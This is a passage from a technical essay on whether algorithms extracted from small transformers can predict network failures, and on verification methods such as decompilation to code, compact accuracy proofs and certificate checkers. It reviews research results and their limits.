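For a number made of k ones, the right answer is 2^k, but the network writes half that, 2^(k−1). The extracted algorithm shows only that something must go wrong on these inputs, and the exact form of the wrong answer came from observing the network.

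The natural-order network failed on every one of these inputs. Ordinary tests could easily miss this failure. At most 17 of the numbers up to 131,071 are all ones in binary, so 1,000 random tests would include at least one of them only about 12% of the time. A network that failed on all 17 and nothing else would be 99.987% accurate. The chance is even smaller with longer numbers. If a tester picks a random length between 18 and 41 binary digits and then a random number of that length, it will be all ones about once in 1.6 million draws.

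These numbers come up much more often in real programs. The largest unsigned 8-bit and 16-bit integers, 255 and 65,535, are all ones in binary, and a counter that runs from 1 to a million passes through 19 such numbers. A program that used the shortcut to count up from 4 would go 5, 6, 7 and back to 4, and the loop would never finish.

In their later paper, Zhang and colleagues write that nobody can identify such edge cases beforehand, because that requires understanding the learned algorithm. This seems too strong. Numbers made only of ones are the inputs on which the recursion runs all the way down to its base case, so a tester who knew the function's definition would have good reason to try them. The researchers' plots of accuracy by recursion depth also show the networks failing at the greatest depths. Reading out the algorithm explained this failure, but careful testing could also have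 found it.

### What the 91% counts

The predicted failure set of an extracted algorithm contains the inputs on which the algorithm predicts the network will give a wrong answer. Here it is the set of numbers made only of ones. The prediction can be judged by its failure rate, which is the share of inputs in the set on which the network fails, and by its coverage, which is the share of all the network's failures that lie in the set. If the set contains a single failing input and the network also fails on a thousand others, the failure rate is 100% but the coverage is only about 0.1%.

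The failure rate inside the set was 100% in natural order. In the detailed results, the 91% is the share of one natural-order network's failures in which the answer had one 0 too few, an error that Zhang and colleagues attribute to the flaw in the shortcut. This is not the coverage, although the abstract describes the 91% as the share of failure cases that the researchers could predict.

This figure is based on the form of the wrong answer, whereas coverage is based on the input, so the two could differ. If the network answered 1100 instead of 11000 for the input 10111, the mistake would count towards the 91%, but 10111 is not in the predicted failure set because it contains a 0. Zhang and colleagues do not give the total number of failures or a breakdown by input, so the coverage is unknown.

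The later paper suggests that some failures did lie outside the set. Zhang and colleagues list a second kind of edge case, in which the recursion ends at the number 10. These inputs are 10 followed by any number of ones, such as 101, 1011 and 10111. The shortcut gives the right answer for all of them when followed exactly, but the researchers list them among the inputs that the trained networks handled badly. An algorithm can therefore describe a network's general method correctly without accounting for some of the mistakes the network makes in carrying it out.

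A prediction is most convincing when researchers make it before they see the results. Zhang and colleagues describe noticing that the networks failed near the maximum recursion depth, and then explain why the learned algorithm would fail there. They do not report first specifying which inputs should fail and then testing that prediction on fresh inputs.

### How training changes the algorithm

The 91% also applies to only one training setting. Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate, which determines how far each training step changes the network, by multiplying its usual schedule by a factor C. The natural-order network developed a recursion head with C close to 1 but not with a small C, where it also followed the extracted algorithm less closely on longer numbers.

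The difference was hard to see in the training results. When the researchers limited the training examples to a recursion depth of 3, the network with the small learning rate still had near-perfect training accuracy, but its test accuracy fell more steeply than that of the network with the larger learning rate. In reversed order, limiting the depth did little harm at either learning rate. Two networks with the same design, the same training data and almost the same training accuracy can work differently inside, so an algorithm extracted from one may not predict the failures of the other.

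The second task, tree traversal, shows that a network may also fail to find any shortcut. In a binary tree, each node holds a value and has a left and a right branch, either of which may be empty. A preorder traversal lists a node before its two branches, while an inorder traversal lists the left branch, then the node, then the right branch. Take a tree with "a" at the top, "c" on its left and "t" on its right. As text, it looks like this:

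Branch a (Branch c Leaf Leaf) (Branch t Leaf Leaf)

The preorder traversal is a, c, t. The trained network produced it by reading the text in order and ignoring everything except the values, which also worked on trees it had never seen. The inorder traversal is c, a, t, so the network has to hold back "a" until it has finished the left branch, and do the same at every level of a larger tree. It failed completely on this task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a network that reads a sequence has no easy shortcut for inorder traversal and would need something like a stack, a list of unfinished work it can return to.

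When the researchers also split the traversal into smaller steps, the networks learned tricks for a fixed number of steps, such as skipping exactly two layers of brackets to find the next value. Zhang and colleagues found that networks with more layers or attention heads could process more complex trees, which is consistent with different heads handling different depths. They expect accuracy to fall as trees get deeper, but this general trend does not identify a set of failing inputs like the one for the successor function.

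Limits on what a transformer can compute do not explain the failure on the successor function. In the later paper, networks with one or two layers learned to carry out a single step of the recursion almost perfectly, even on numbers about 20 digits longer than those in training. A program that applied such a network repeatedly until no steps remained could compute the successor of any number in that range. The shortcut arose when the network had to learn the whole function at once from inputs and outputs.

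### Sending predicted failures to a symbolic tool

A tool can use a predicted failure set as a guard. Before running the network, it checks whether the input is in the set and, if so, passes the input to a conventional program instead. For the successor function, the check is a single pass through the digits to look for a 0. Computing the successor directly takes hardly any longer, so this task doesn't need a network. A guard is useful only if checking whether an input is in the set is much easier than solving the problem.

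The failure rate inside the set determines how much work the guard wastes. At 100%, the guard diverts only inputs that the network would have got wrong. If the network fails on a share e of inputs and the set has coverage c, the guard reduces the error rate to e(1 − c), assuming that the conventional program makes no mistakes. With 91% coverage, the error rate would fall by a factor of about 11. This could bring a tool below its break-even error rate, but only if it was already fairly close.

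Coverage also depends on which inputs people use. In an invented example, suppose a tester examines 20-digit binary numbers and gives equal weight to each of the 20 possible counts of 1s at the end. The number made only of 1s then accounts for 5% of the tests. If the network fails on that number, and these failures make up 91% of the total, the other failures make up about 0.5% of the tests. If users instead enter random 20-digit binary numbers, the all-ones number turns up once in 524,288 inputs. If the other failures are spread evenly over the remaining numbers, the network still gets about 0.5% of inputs wrong, and the guard removes fewer than one failure in 2,000.

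For the same reason, testers cannot use the unexplained 9% to bound how often the guarded tool will fail. It is a share of the failures in one set of tests, and converting it to a failure rate requires knowing how many inputs were tested and how they were chosen. To put an upper bound on the remaining error rate, testers would have to sample inputs outside the predicted failure set. Showing that errors are extremely rare among those inputs would take as many tests as it does for an unguarded network.

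An extracted account can also fail on inputs that look ordinary. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) searched for the inputs on which circuits, small parts of a language model that supposedly perform a task, differ most from the full model. In one task, the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The worst inputs looked ordinary and the full model answered them correctly, but the circuit confidently chose the wrong name. A guard based on that circuit would have misjudged these sentences.

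A simpler check, rejecting every answer no larger than the input, would do better than the guard on the failures that Zhang and colleagues counted. An answer with one 0 too few is never larger than the input, so the check would catch all the failures in the 91%, whatever the inputs were, without anyone having to look inside the network. It would miss wrong answers that are larger than the input.

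Developers who know about a failure may prefer to remove it through training. Zhang and colleagues found that repeating the edge cases many times in the training data improved the results on them considerably, with little effect on other inputs. They also tried giving the edge cases more weight in each training step, but this made the network worse on ordinary inputs.

Retraining also makes the old prediction out of date. If the new network handles numbers made of ones, a guard that still diverts them only wastes a little work. The greater risk is that the network has learned a different procedure with different weak points. A change of learning rate was enough to alter the algorithm, so developers would have to extract it again after every retraining and show that it matches the network.

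### Predicting failures since 2024

The closest later parallel also involves small transformers and binary numbers. In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 networks on a function from the Collatz problem. The function takes an odd number n, replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves the result until it is odd. For example, 7 becomes 11, 17 and 26, and then 13. The first step repeats as many times as there are 1s at the end of n in binary, the same quantity that sets the recursion depth in the successor task.

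The networks used number bases from 2 to 57, and their accuracy ranged from 25% to 99.7%. In every base, they learned the function one group of inputs at a time, where the inputs in a group share the same binary ending and the same numbers of loop rounds. The base 11 network was almost always right on numbers ending in 001 or 1011 in binary, and right less than 1% of the time on any other group. If we predict that it fails on all other odd numbers, the reported accuracies imply that it does fail on over 99% of them and that they include about 99% of its failures.

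Both measures are therefore excellent, but Charton and Narayanan found the groups by comparing inputs with outputs, without examining the networks' weights. They then used number theory to explain why these groups matter. In over 90% of failures, the networks did the right arithmetic but used the wrong number of rounds. Different networks also tended to fail on the same inputs. Two networks that were each 81% accurate were both wrong on 16,955 of 100,000 test inputs, and only one was wrong on another 2,048. For this function, the inputs on which one network fails would be a good guide to where the other fails.

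Larger models may not have a single algorithm to extract. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) studied how seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, choose the right number of closing brackets at the end of a line of code. It found many components that each pushed the model towards an answer. A few were reliable over a wide range of inputs, while most worked only in narrow cases and added noise elsewhere. The models made errors when the unreliable components outweighed the reliable ones.

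In CodeLlama-7b, one attention head was right almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model. Rai and colleagues used this finding to strengthen the reliable components, which raised accuracy on the task from 0% to around 100% in some cases. But to predict an individual failure, they would have needed to know how the competing contributions of all the components added up for that input. A short, readable procedure might therefore describe the best head very well and still not predict the model's behavior.

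Other researchers predict failures with a score instead of a set. A common way to judge such a score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, start from a mechanism that researchers have already identified. In one task, a model must decide whether a price lies between two bounds, which it can do by making two comparisons and combining the results. To judge a new answer, they copy the model's internal values for these steps into its processing of other inputs and check whether the output changes as the mechanism predicts. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use its usual method.

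They tested this on Llama-3-8B with inputs changed in irrelevant ways, such as a new currency symbol or added typos. The method did best on 8 of the 10 changes. When the currency format changed, its AUROC was about 86%, compared with 63% for the model's own confidence. This supports the idea that knowing the mechanism helps predict failures on unfamiliar inputs. However, none of the five tasks involved code or formal proofs, and the method works only if the mechanism is already known.

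In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with more readable substitutes, graphed which internal features influenced each step of its written reasoning, and trained a classifier to tell the graphs of correct steps from those of incorrect ones. Their method does not require knowing the mechanism.

| Task | AUROC | Correct steps flagged when the alarm catches 95% of errors |
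|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 37.1% |
| True-or-false expressions | 75.9% | 79.2% |
| School mathematics problems | 70.2% | 79.6% |

The method beat all the alternatives that Zhao and colleagues tried, but it would be an inefficient way to screen for errors. Only 0.2% of the steps in the true-or-false task were wrong. Out of 100,000 steps, a threshold set to catch 95% of the errors would flag about 190 wrong steps and 79,000 correct ones, so the conventional tool would have to handle most of the steps, and about ten errors would still get through. The signs of error also differed from task to task, and Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for routine checking.

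Results for code are weaker than they first appear. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for internal features of the small model Gemma-2-2b that signal a wrong program. The best feature flagged 98.5% of the wrong programs, and 70.3% of the programs it flagged were wrong, for an F1 score of 0.821. But 70.1% of the model's programs failed their tests, so flagging every program would give a slightly higher F1 of 0.824. The feature's AUROC of about 0.6 better shows how little it adds.

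*On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) uses internal signals for an easier task, choosing the most promising of several candidate programs without running tests. Such a ranking doesn't establish that the chosen program is correct, but it can be useful even if it is often wrong, because it only has to improve on a random choice.

*MathAdv* (2026) classifies the failures of models that write proofs in Lean. Many failed proofs start from a reasonable idea but leave out a necessary step, use a tactic that cannot prove the claim, or cite a lemma that does not exist. These categories come from reading the failed proofs, not from examining the models' internal workings, and they do not predict which theorems a model will fail to prove.

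Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to predict the next Lean tactic in simple logic problems, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from proofs of p and q. They extracted circuits that were sufficient for the right predictions. In one network, they found components used for proofs that combine several rules but not for the corresponding single-rule proofs. Disabling these components reduced accuracy on the combined proofs and left it largely intact on the simple ones. This result predicts what a damaged network will get wrong, which is easier than predicting the mistakes of an intact one.

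Sheng and Fu's main result is a warning for anyone who wants to build a guard on an extracted mechanism. They compared an ordinary network with one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero. When they listed the most important attention heads in each and broke ties by a fixed rule, the two networks seemed to share most of their mechanism, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. Two careful researchers could therefore extract different mechanisms from the same network, each sufficient for the right answers on the inputs they tested, and have no reason to expect the same failures on other inputs.

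## Showing that an extracted algorithm matches the network

Suppose researchers extract an algorithm from a network that has learned to find the largest of four numbers. A safety argument then involves three objects: the specification (the output is one of the four numbers, and none of them is larger), the extracted algorithm and the network. The correctness gap is any difference between what the algorithm does and what the specification requires, and the faithfulness gap is any difference between the algorithm and the network.

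Ordinary tools can often close the correctness gap, because a readable algorithm is a program that people can analyse or prove theorems about. But those theorems can't be applied to the network until someone also closes the faithfulness gap. An extracted algorithm is faithful if it gives the same output as the network on every input in a stated domain, such as all lists of up to seven numbers. Matching most of the network's outputs isn't enough, because the network's rare errors may all occur on the inputs where the two differ.

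For any way of choosing inputs,

network's error rate ≤ algorithm's error rate + rate at which the two disagree.

The network's error rate is at most the algorithm's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree, because whenever the network is wrong, either the algorithm is also wrong or the two disagree. A correctness proof shows that the algorithm's error rate is zero, but testers still have to estimate the disagreement rate from samples. If the specification allows only one right answer per input, every disagreement with a proved algorithm is an error by the network, so measuring disagreement is the same as testing the network against the right answers. In that case, the proof adds nothing to our knowledge of the network.

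One way to avoid this problem is to discard the network and run the extracted algorithm in its place. Differences between the two then no longer affect safety, since only the algorithm produces answers. However, the algorithm may be less accurate than the network.

### Networks built to become code

A standard transformer stores many pieces of information in the same list of numbers, which makes them hard to separate. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, changed the design to prevent this mixing. Their networks, called Transformer Programs, keep separate named variables, such as the symbol at each position and the position itself. Some attention heads follow a rule for which positions match, such as "from position 3, look at position 2", and copy a variable from the nearest match. Other heads count the matches, and the remaining layers are lookup tables with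 two inputs.

Standard training adjusts a network in small steps, so it cannot handle all-or-nothing choices. Each choice therefore starts as a weighted mixture of the options. Lowering a setting called the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training pushes each mixture towards a single option. After training, the procedure picks the most likely option for each choice and writes each head and table as a Python function. Friedman and colleagues call the result "functionally identical" to the network. This is true of the network after its mixtures are rounded to single options, provided the converter has no bugs, so they did not need to measure agreement.

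Transformer Programs were tested on seven small tasks, including reversing, sorting and counting symbols and checking brackets. Each test set had 2,000 inputs of at most 8 symbols, or 16 for brackets. On five tasks, the best program got over 99% of the output symbols right. On the hardest, listing symbols by how often they occur, it got 75.7%. The method also worked on some language tasks. When labelling names in news articles, a Transformer Program had an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer.

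On most of the seven tasks, however, standard transformers were more accurate, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting, which had longer inputs and more symbols. The cause seems to be training, since the design can express better programs than training finds. For reversing strings of up to 16 symbols, networks trained from scratch got about 24% of symbols right. When the researchers copied the attention rules and lookup-table inputs from a known solution by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%.

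Exact conversion also does not narrow the correctness gap. In one sorting program of about 300 lines, a head checks whether the input contains a 1 when filling an early position, and whether it contains a 4 when filling most later ones. It then makes that number a more likely answer. The program combines many such rules of thumb and was over 99% accurate, but nobody would expect to prove that it sorts every list.

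The Discrete Transformer (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, *Weights to Code*, 2026) extends the idea to arithmetic. Its variables are ordinary numbers, its attention heads copy a number from one position to another, and its small subnetworks each compute a function of two numbers. Extraction involves more guesswork than in Transformer Programs. For each head, the researchers check whether it nearly always reads from a fixed number of places back, or nearly always selects the largest or smallest number in a window. For each subnetwork, a search program tries formulas until one fits the subnetwork's recorded inputs and outputs. The method then joins these pieces into a Python program, leaving out those with very little weight.

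One network learned to compute whether two neighbouring bits, x and y, differ. The extracted code is a formula with coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56, which simplifies to x + y − 2xy. With the printed coefficients, the code gives about 0.006 for two 0s, 0.995 when the bits differ and −0.014 for two 1s. These round to the right answers. Because each output depends on only two bits, checking all four cases proves that the code is correct, but not that it matches the network, since a formula fitted to recorded values can be wrong for other values.

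Zhang, Bi and colleagues measured how often the extracted programs were correct on test data. The programs scored perfectly on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, 0.99 and 0.98 on two others, and 0.67 and 0.02 on tasks named "div_3" and "magnetic". For five tasks with continuous values, the researchers reported only the typical size of the error, which was below 0.01. These figures suit someone who wants to run the program instead of the network. They are less informative about faithfulness, because a score of 0.02 could mean either that the network never learned the task or that the extraction went wrong.

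### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate transformers with a standard design and standard training into a version of RASP. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their translation creates a variable for every path that information can take through the layers. They prove that the resulting program computes exactly the same function as the network if layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers between layers, acts linearly.

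The exact program is usually too long to read. For a network that finds the most frequent symbol in a string, the program has 56 lines if the network has one layer and 16,201,616 lines if the network has four. The second step therefore removes everything that makes little difference to the output, and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple standard operations where it can. This reduced both programs to equivalent three-line programs that count each symbol and output the one with the highest count.

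After pruning, the program is no longer guaranteed to match the network, as the exact translation was. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of randomly chosen inputs of up to about 150 symbols. To agree on an input, the two must give the same prediction at every scored position, which is stricter than counting single symbols. By the inequality above, a proof that such a program is always right would show only that the network is wrong on at most 10% of these inputs. For the most frequent symbol, tests had already put the networks' accuracy above 98%. A program that is always right also can't be used to predict the network's failures, because they all occur on inputs where the two disagree.

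The researchers trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols. On eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, the best network also worked on inputs up to three times as long, and the researchers could decompile a network for each of these eight tasks. They could not decompile one for the other three: copying strings with repeated symbols, adding binary numbers, and deciding whether a string has an even number of 1s. They also trained networks to recognize 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules. They decompiled nine of the 14 networks that worked on longer inputs and none of the three that did not.

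Huang and colleagues attribute these failures to the networks, which may rely on rules too complicated for a short program to capture. That is plausible, but the failures still limit the method's value for safety, because it tends to yield no algorithm for networks that break down on unfamiliar inputs. Users would most want to predict the errors of those networks.

The extracted programs were fairly stable. Ten networks trained on the most-frequent-symbol task from different random starting points had seven different internal structures after pruning, but extraction produced the same program from all ten. This is more encouraging than Sheng and Fu's finding that the extracted mechanism can depend on the extraction method.

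Proving that the algorithm matches the network would be better than testing it on a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verifiers to find circuits that provably agree with the full network throughout a continuous region of inputs. But a circuit is still a piece of a network, and someone would have to turn it into a readable algorithm without losing the guarantee.

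### What the accuracy scores missed

The most thorough check of extracted programs so far is *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, by Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026). They trained 2,160 Transformer Programs on nine tasks. They separately tested the network with its mixtures still in place, the rounded network, and the Python program, because the three might give different answers.

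Partway through training, one network that added numbers of one or two digits got 90.50% of sums right before rounding. The Python program extracted at the same point got 14.16% right, even though its scoring was slightly more lenient. Most of the loss probably comes from rounding, because later parts of the network had adapted to receiving mixtures. Training to the end, with the temperature falling all the way, gave an accuracy of 56.12%. Discarding the network at the earlier point and keeping only the program would have removed the faithfulness gap but lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points.

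Earlier work scored each output symbol separately. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right, which is what a user of a sorting or adding program needs. The table shows the best of 240 networks for each task, then the best result after they changed the training.

| Task | Symbols right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes | Wrong answer found after changes? |
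|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting each value | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversing | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets of one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets of two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Counting values with equal counts | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
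| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

The two ranking scores are not comparable because the later one comes from a network before rounding and a test set with more ties. The "No" entries cover only lists of up to seven values for the two counting tasks and up to six for sorting. The first counting and sorting programs also made mistakes, despite scoring 100% on their test sets.

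### A counting program that could not answer seven

For each value in a list, the counting program gives the number of times that the value appears. For 1, 5, 1, 2, the right answer is 2, 1, 2, 1. One extracted program got every list in its test set right, but an automatic search for errors found that it failed on a list of seven 4s, giving seven 6s instead of seven 7s.

Reading the code explained the failure. The program correctly counted seven copies, but it could only choose an answer from the labels 1 to 6, because the labels came from the training data and no training example had the answer 7. Random sampling can easily leave such gaps. Only six of the 335,922 possible lists (one to seven values, drawn from six symbols) contain the same value seven times. A training set of 16,000 examples drawn uniformly from all the lists would include none of those six about 75% of the time.

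To find out how common such failures were, Lee and colleagues ran another network with the same design on all 335,922 lists. It was wrong on 42 of them: all six lists with seven identical values, and 36 of the 216 lists in which a value appears exactly six times. A missing label cannot explain the 36 errors on lists with six identical values, because 6 was among this network's labels.

Random testing would probably have missed all of these failures. The probability that 1,000 lists chosen evenly at random include none of the 42 is

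(1 − 42/335,922)^1,000 ≈ 0.88.

Finding even one with 95% probability would take about 24,000 random tests. Testing every list takes only 14 times as many and leaves no doubt about the result.

Lee and colleagues then retrained the network from five random starting points, using many more training lists in which one value appears often. All five new networks were right on all 335,922 lists. If the code that ran the check was right, this proves that the rounded networks are correct for every list of up to seven values. The researchers did not repeat the full check on the extracted Python programs, though conversion should not change the answers.

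A similar repair to the sorting task at first made things worse. Adding lists with many repeated values fixed the mistakes on lists of six identical values, but the average number of failures among all 19,530 possible lists rose from 11 to about 48. A developer who checked only the original mistakes would have thought the repair had worked. Roughly 30 retraining runs produced only one network with no failures.

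### Checking a bounded domain

A tester can cover every input in a bounded domain either by running the program on each one, as in the counting task, or by using a solver to search for a mistake. Lee and colleagues translated each network's operations and its specification into logical constraints. They then used the popular solver Z3 to check whether any input of a given length satisfies the constraints but breaks the specification. If Z3 returned an input, they ran the Python program on it to confirm the mistake. If Z3 proved that no such input exists, the result was reliable only to the extent that the translation was accurate.

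Here the solver was slower than trying every input, although solvers can sometimes rule out huge numbers of inputs at once. On the task of counting values with equal counts, it took about 100 minutes to check lists of six values. For lists of seven, it had not finished after eight hours, and the researchers ran the program on all 279,936 lists instead. Each extra value multiplies the number of lists by six, so there are about 3.7 × 10^15 lists of 20 values. Neither method could cover that many, so checking them would require another approach, such as a proof by induction on list length.

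The constraints can also leave out part of the specification. In the ranking task, values with equal counts must appear in the order they first occur in the input, but the constraints given to the solver did not include this rule. The mistakes the solver found were real, but if it had found none, the program could still have put tied values in the wrong order.

The ranking task also shows that code can be readable and still explain little. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the right answer is 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 through the code. The program picks the answer with the highest total score, and before it adds the count of 4s, 3 leads 4 by 15.894 points to 15.797. The program correctly counts four 4s, but adding that count takes 8.584 points from 3 and only 1.445 from 4, so 4 wins. A program from a later round of training also counted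 correctly but gave 4, 1, 1.

Each program has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts. The researchers could explain why a program failed on a particular list, but they did not recover its general method for ranking values. The Python code reproduces the behavior of the rounded network, so people can run it and list its failures on short inputs. Unlike the binary successor shortcut, the code does not provide a simple description of when it fails, so people cannot predict its output without running it.

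### Proving accuracy without a faithful algorithm

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove a minimum accuracy for the network itself, and knowing the extracted algorithm helps them keep the proof short. If their account of the algorithm is inaccurate, the minimum they can prove is lower, but the proof is still valid.

Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers to give the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the networks, but takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations.

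A shorter proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to any network of this design, never gives a result higher than the network's true accuracy. The second is that calculation, carried out on the weights of one network. The aim is to find a calculation that takes much less compute than running the network on every input but still gives a high lower bound on its accuracy.

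Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller number, then copies what it attends to. The order of the list hardly matters. They also proved that if a network of this design is right on certain simple lists, it is right on more complicated ones. The simple lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last in the list and one other. Checking only these lists gives the proof they call cubic, because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations and assume the worst case for whatever the approximations leave out.

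| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check the simple lists (cubic) | 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Approximate parts of the network as well | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than running the network on every list, but it guarantees much less. The networks were wrong on about 13,000 lists on average, while the proof shows only that they were wrong on at most about 790,000. Among the shortest proofs, those for networks that matched the approximations more closely proved higher accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade an account of how a network works, since a better account allows a shorter proof, a higher proved accuracy or both.

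The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is the error left over from approximation. When Gross and colleagues approximated several consecutive steps separately, the true combined error stayed small. But they had no short argument for why the errors didn't accumulate, so they had to assume the worst case in the proof. This made the error bound orders of magnitude too large, and the accuracy they could prove became trivial.

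According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), researchers later applied compact proofs to networks that had learned operations from group theory, and a more detailed explanation again gave a better bound for the same length of proof. But they had to write a new proof by hand for every network and task. The paper outlines how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a second network that describes the activity in all the first network's layers using one set of features.

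Leftover error is still a problem because the bound on it can grow quickly from layer to layer. In the proposed proof, the error bound after each layer is K times the previous bound, plus any new error, where K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference. For example, if K were 3 and every layer added an error of 0.01, the bound would reach 295 after ten layers. In experiments with a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers of one type, but none for the whole model.

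Even a tight compact proof would guarantee less than a soundness proof. It bounds how often the network is wrong on inputs drawn from a stated distribution, but does not identify the inputs the network gets wrong. A proved accuracy of 99.99% could be enough for a user whose inputs follow that distribution and whose break-even error rate is above 0.01%, but not for one who has to withstand attackers.

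### Extracting algorithms in order to verify them

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose making this approach the basis of AI safety. They argue that developers should build powerful AI systems to provably meet human-specified requirements, and that AI tools for interpretability and formal verification will soon make this feasible. A network would first learn a task, and automated tools would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. The verified code would run instead of the network, so there would be no need to show that the two match.

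MIPS, a method that Tegmark developed with Eric Michaud and others, is an early version of the extraction step. It turns small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, into Python programs. Most of the Discrete Transformer's test tasks come from MIPS, and it matches MIPS's results on nearly all the tasks that MIPS solved.

Extraction may not scale, since all the successes so far involve small networks and simple tasks. Lee and colleagues could write correct programs by hand for seven of their nine tasks, and a competent programmer can count the values in a list with a line or two of code. Networks are most useful for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognizing a face or continuing a conversation. Such tasks may have no short program, in which case extraction would produce code as long and obscure as the network's weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues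 think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple RASP program.

Supporters can reply that people don't need to read the code. If AI tools write both the program and the proof, a small checker can confirm the proof however long it is, and better AI will find proofs that people could not. This is a good answer to the objection that the work would take too much labour. It does not help if the extracted code is wrong, as it was for ranking and addition, because then no correctness proof exists. It also assumes that extraction keeps most of the network's accuracy, which can fail even for two-digit sums, where accuracy fell from 90.50% to 14.16%.

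A more modest reply is that developers need not extract everything. A language model may contain small algorithms, such as one for copying a name from earlier in the text, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues suggest that their method might recover some of these. Verified pieces would be useful, but the system would still depend on the parts that nobody had extracted. Gross and colleagues suggest accepting arguments that errors typically cancel, instead of assuming the worst case. This approach might work on larger networks, but it would no longer provide a guarantee.

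Another objection is that a proof needs a specification. "Every output is the number of times the value appears" is easy to state formally, but "the system does no serious harm" is not, and even the solver's specification for the small ranking task left out a rule. Supporters can answer that useful requirements are often much narrower than good behavior. One could prove that a controller never opens two valves at once, or that a program never sends data to an unapproved address, without defining harm. This seems right for software whose effects stay inside a computer. A claim about effects in the physical world also needs a model of that world, and no proof can show that the model is accurate.

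The proposal is therefore most promising for tasks that people can specify exactly but that networks perform better than any program people know how to write. One example is finding a fast order in which to run a set of calculations. For many of these tasks, a separate program can check each answer with little computation, so nobody has to extract the network's algorithm.

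## Learned guesses that a separate checker must accept

Some answers, like "this program is safe", are hard to check on their own. They are much easier to check if they come with a certificate, such as a proof.

Suppose an untrusted program reports that the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. It's easy to check that 21 divides both numbers, but there might be a larger common divisor. If the program also supplies the numbers −3 and 7, the user can check that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Every common divisor of 1,071 and 462 divides the left side, so it also divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. These checks take only a few multiplications and divisions, and they work no matter how the program found −3 and 7.

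### Certificates before machine learning

A certifying algorithm returns each answer with a certificate that can be used to check it. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher began to favour this approach while writing LEDA, a library of algorithms. In the early 1990s, their program declared that a graph could not be drawn without crossing edges, but someone sent them such a drawing. Later versions return either a drawing without crossings or a part of the graph that makes one impossible, so users can check either answer.

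Proof assistants have used a related idea since the 1970s. Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF system had a data type for theorems. Only a few functions could create a value of this type, and each applied one rule of the logic, such as deriving q from p and "p implies q". Users could write proof searches as complicated as they liked, but a search could produce a theorem only by calling those functions, so a bug in the search couldn't prove anything false. Isabelle and HOL Light still follow this approach, while Lean and Rocq get similar protection from their kernels.

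In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee applied the idea to programs from untrusted sources. With proof-carrying code, anyone who wants to run a program inside someone else's operating system must send a proof that the program obeys the owner's rules, for example about which memory it may read. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof has to show, so it rejects a valid proof of something easier. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the rules.

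### Why a mistake costs time instead of safety

The case for using a network in such a tool has three premises:

- The checker is sound, so everything it accepts is true.
- Nothing bypasses the checker. The tool answers "safe" only after the checker has accepted a certificate for that answer.
- The checked statement is the intended one.

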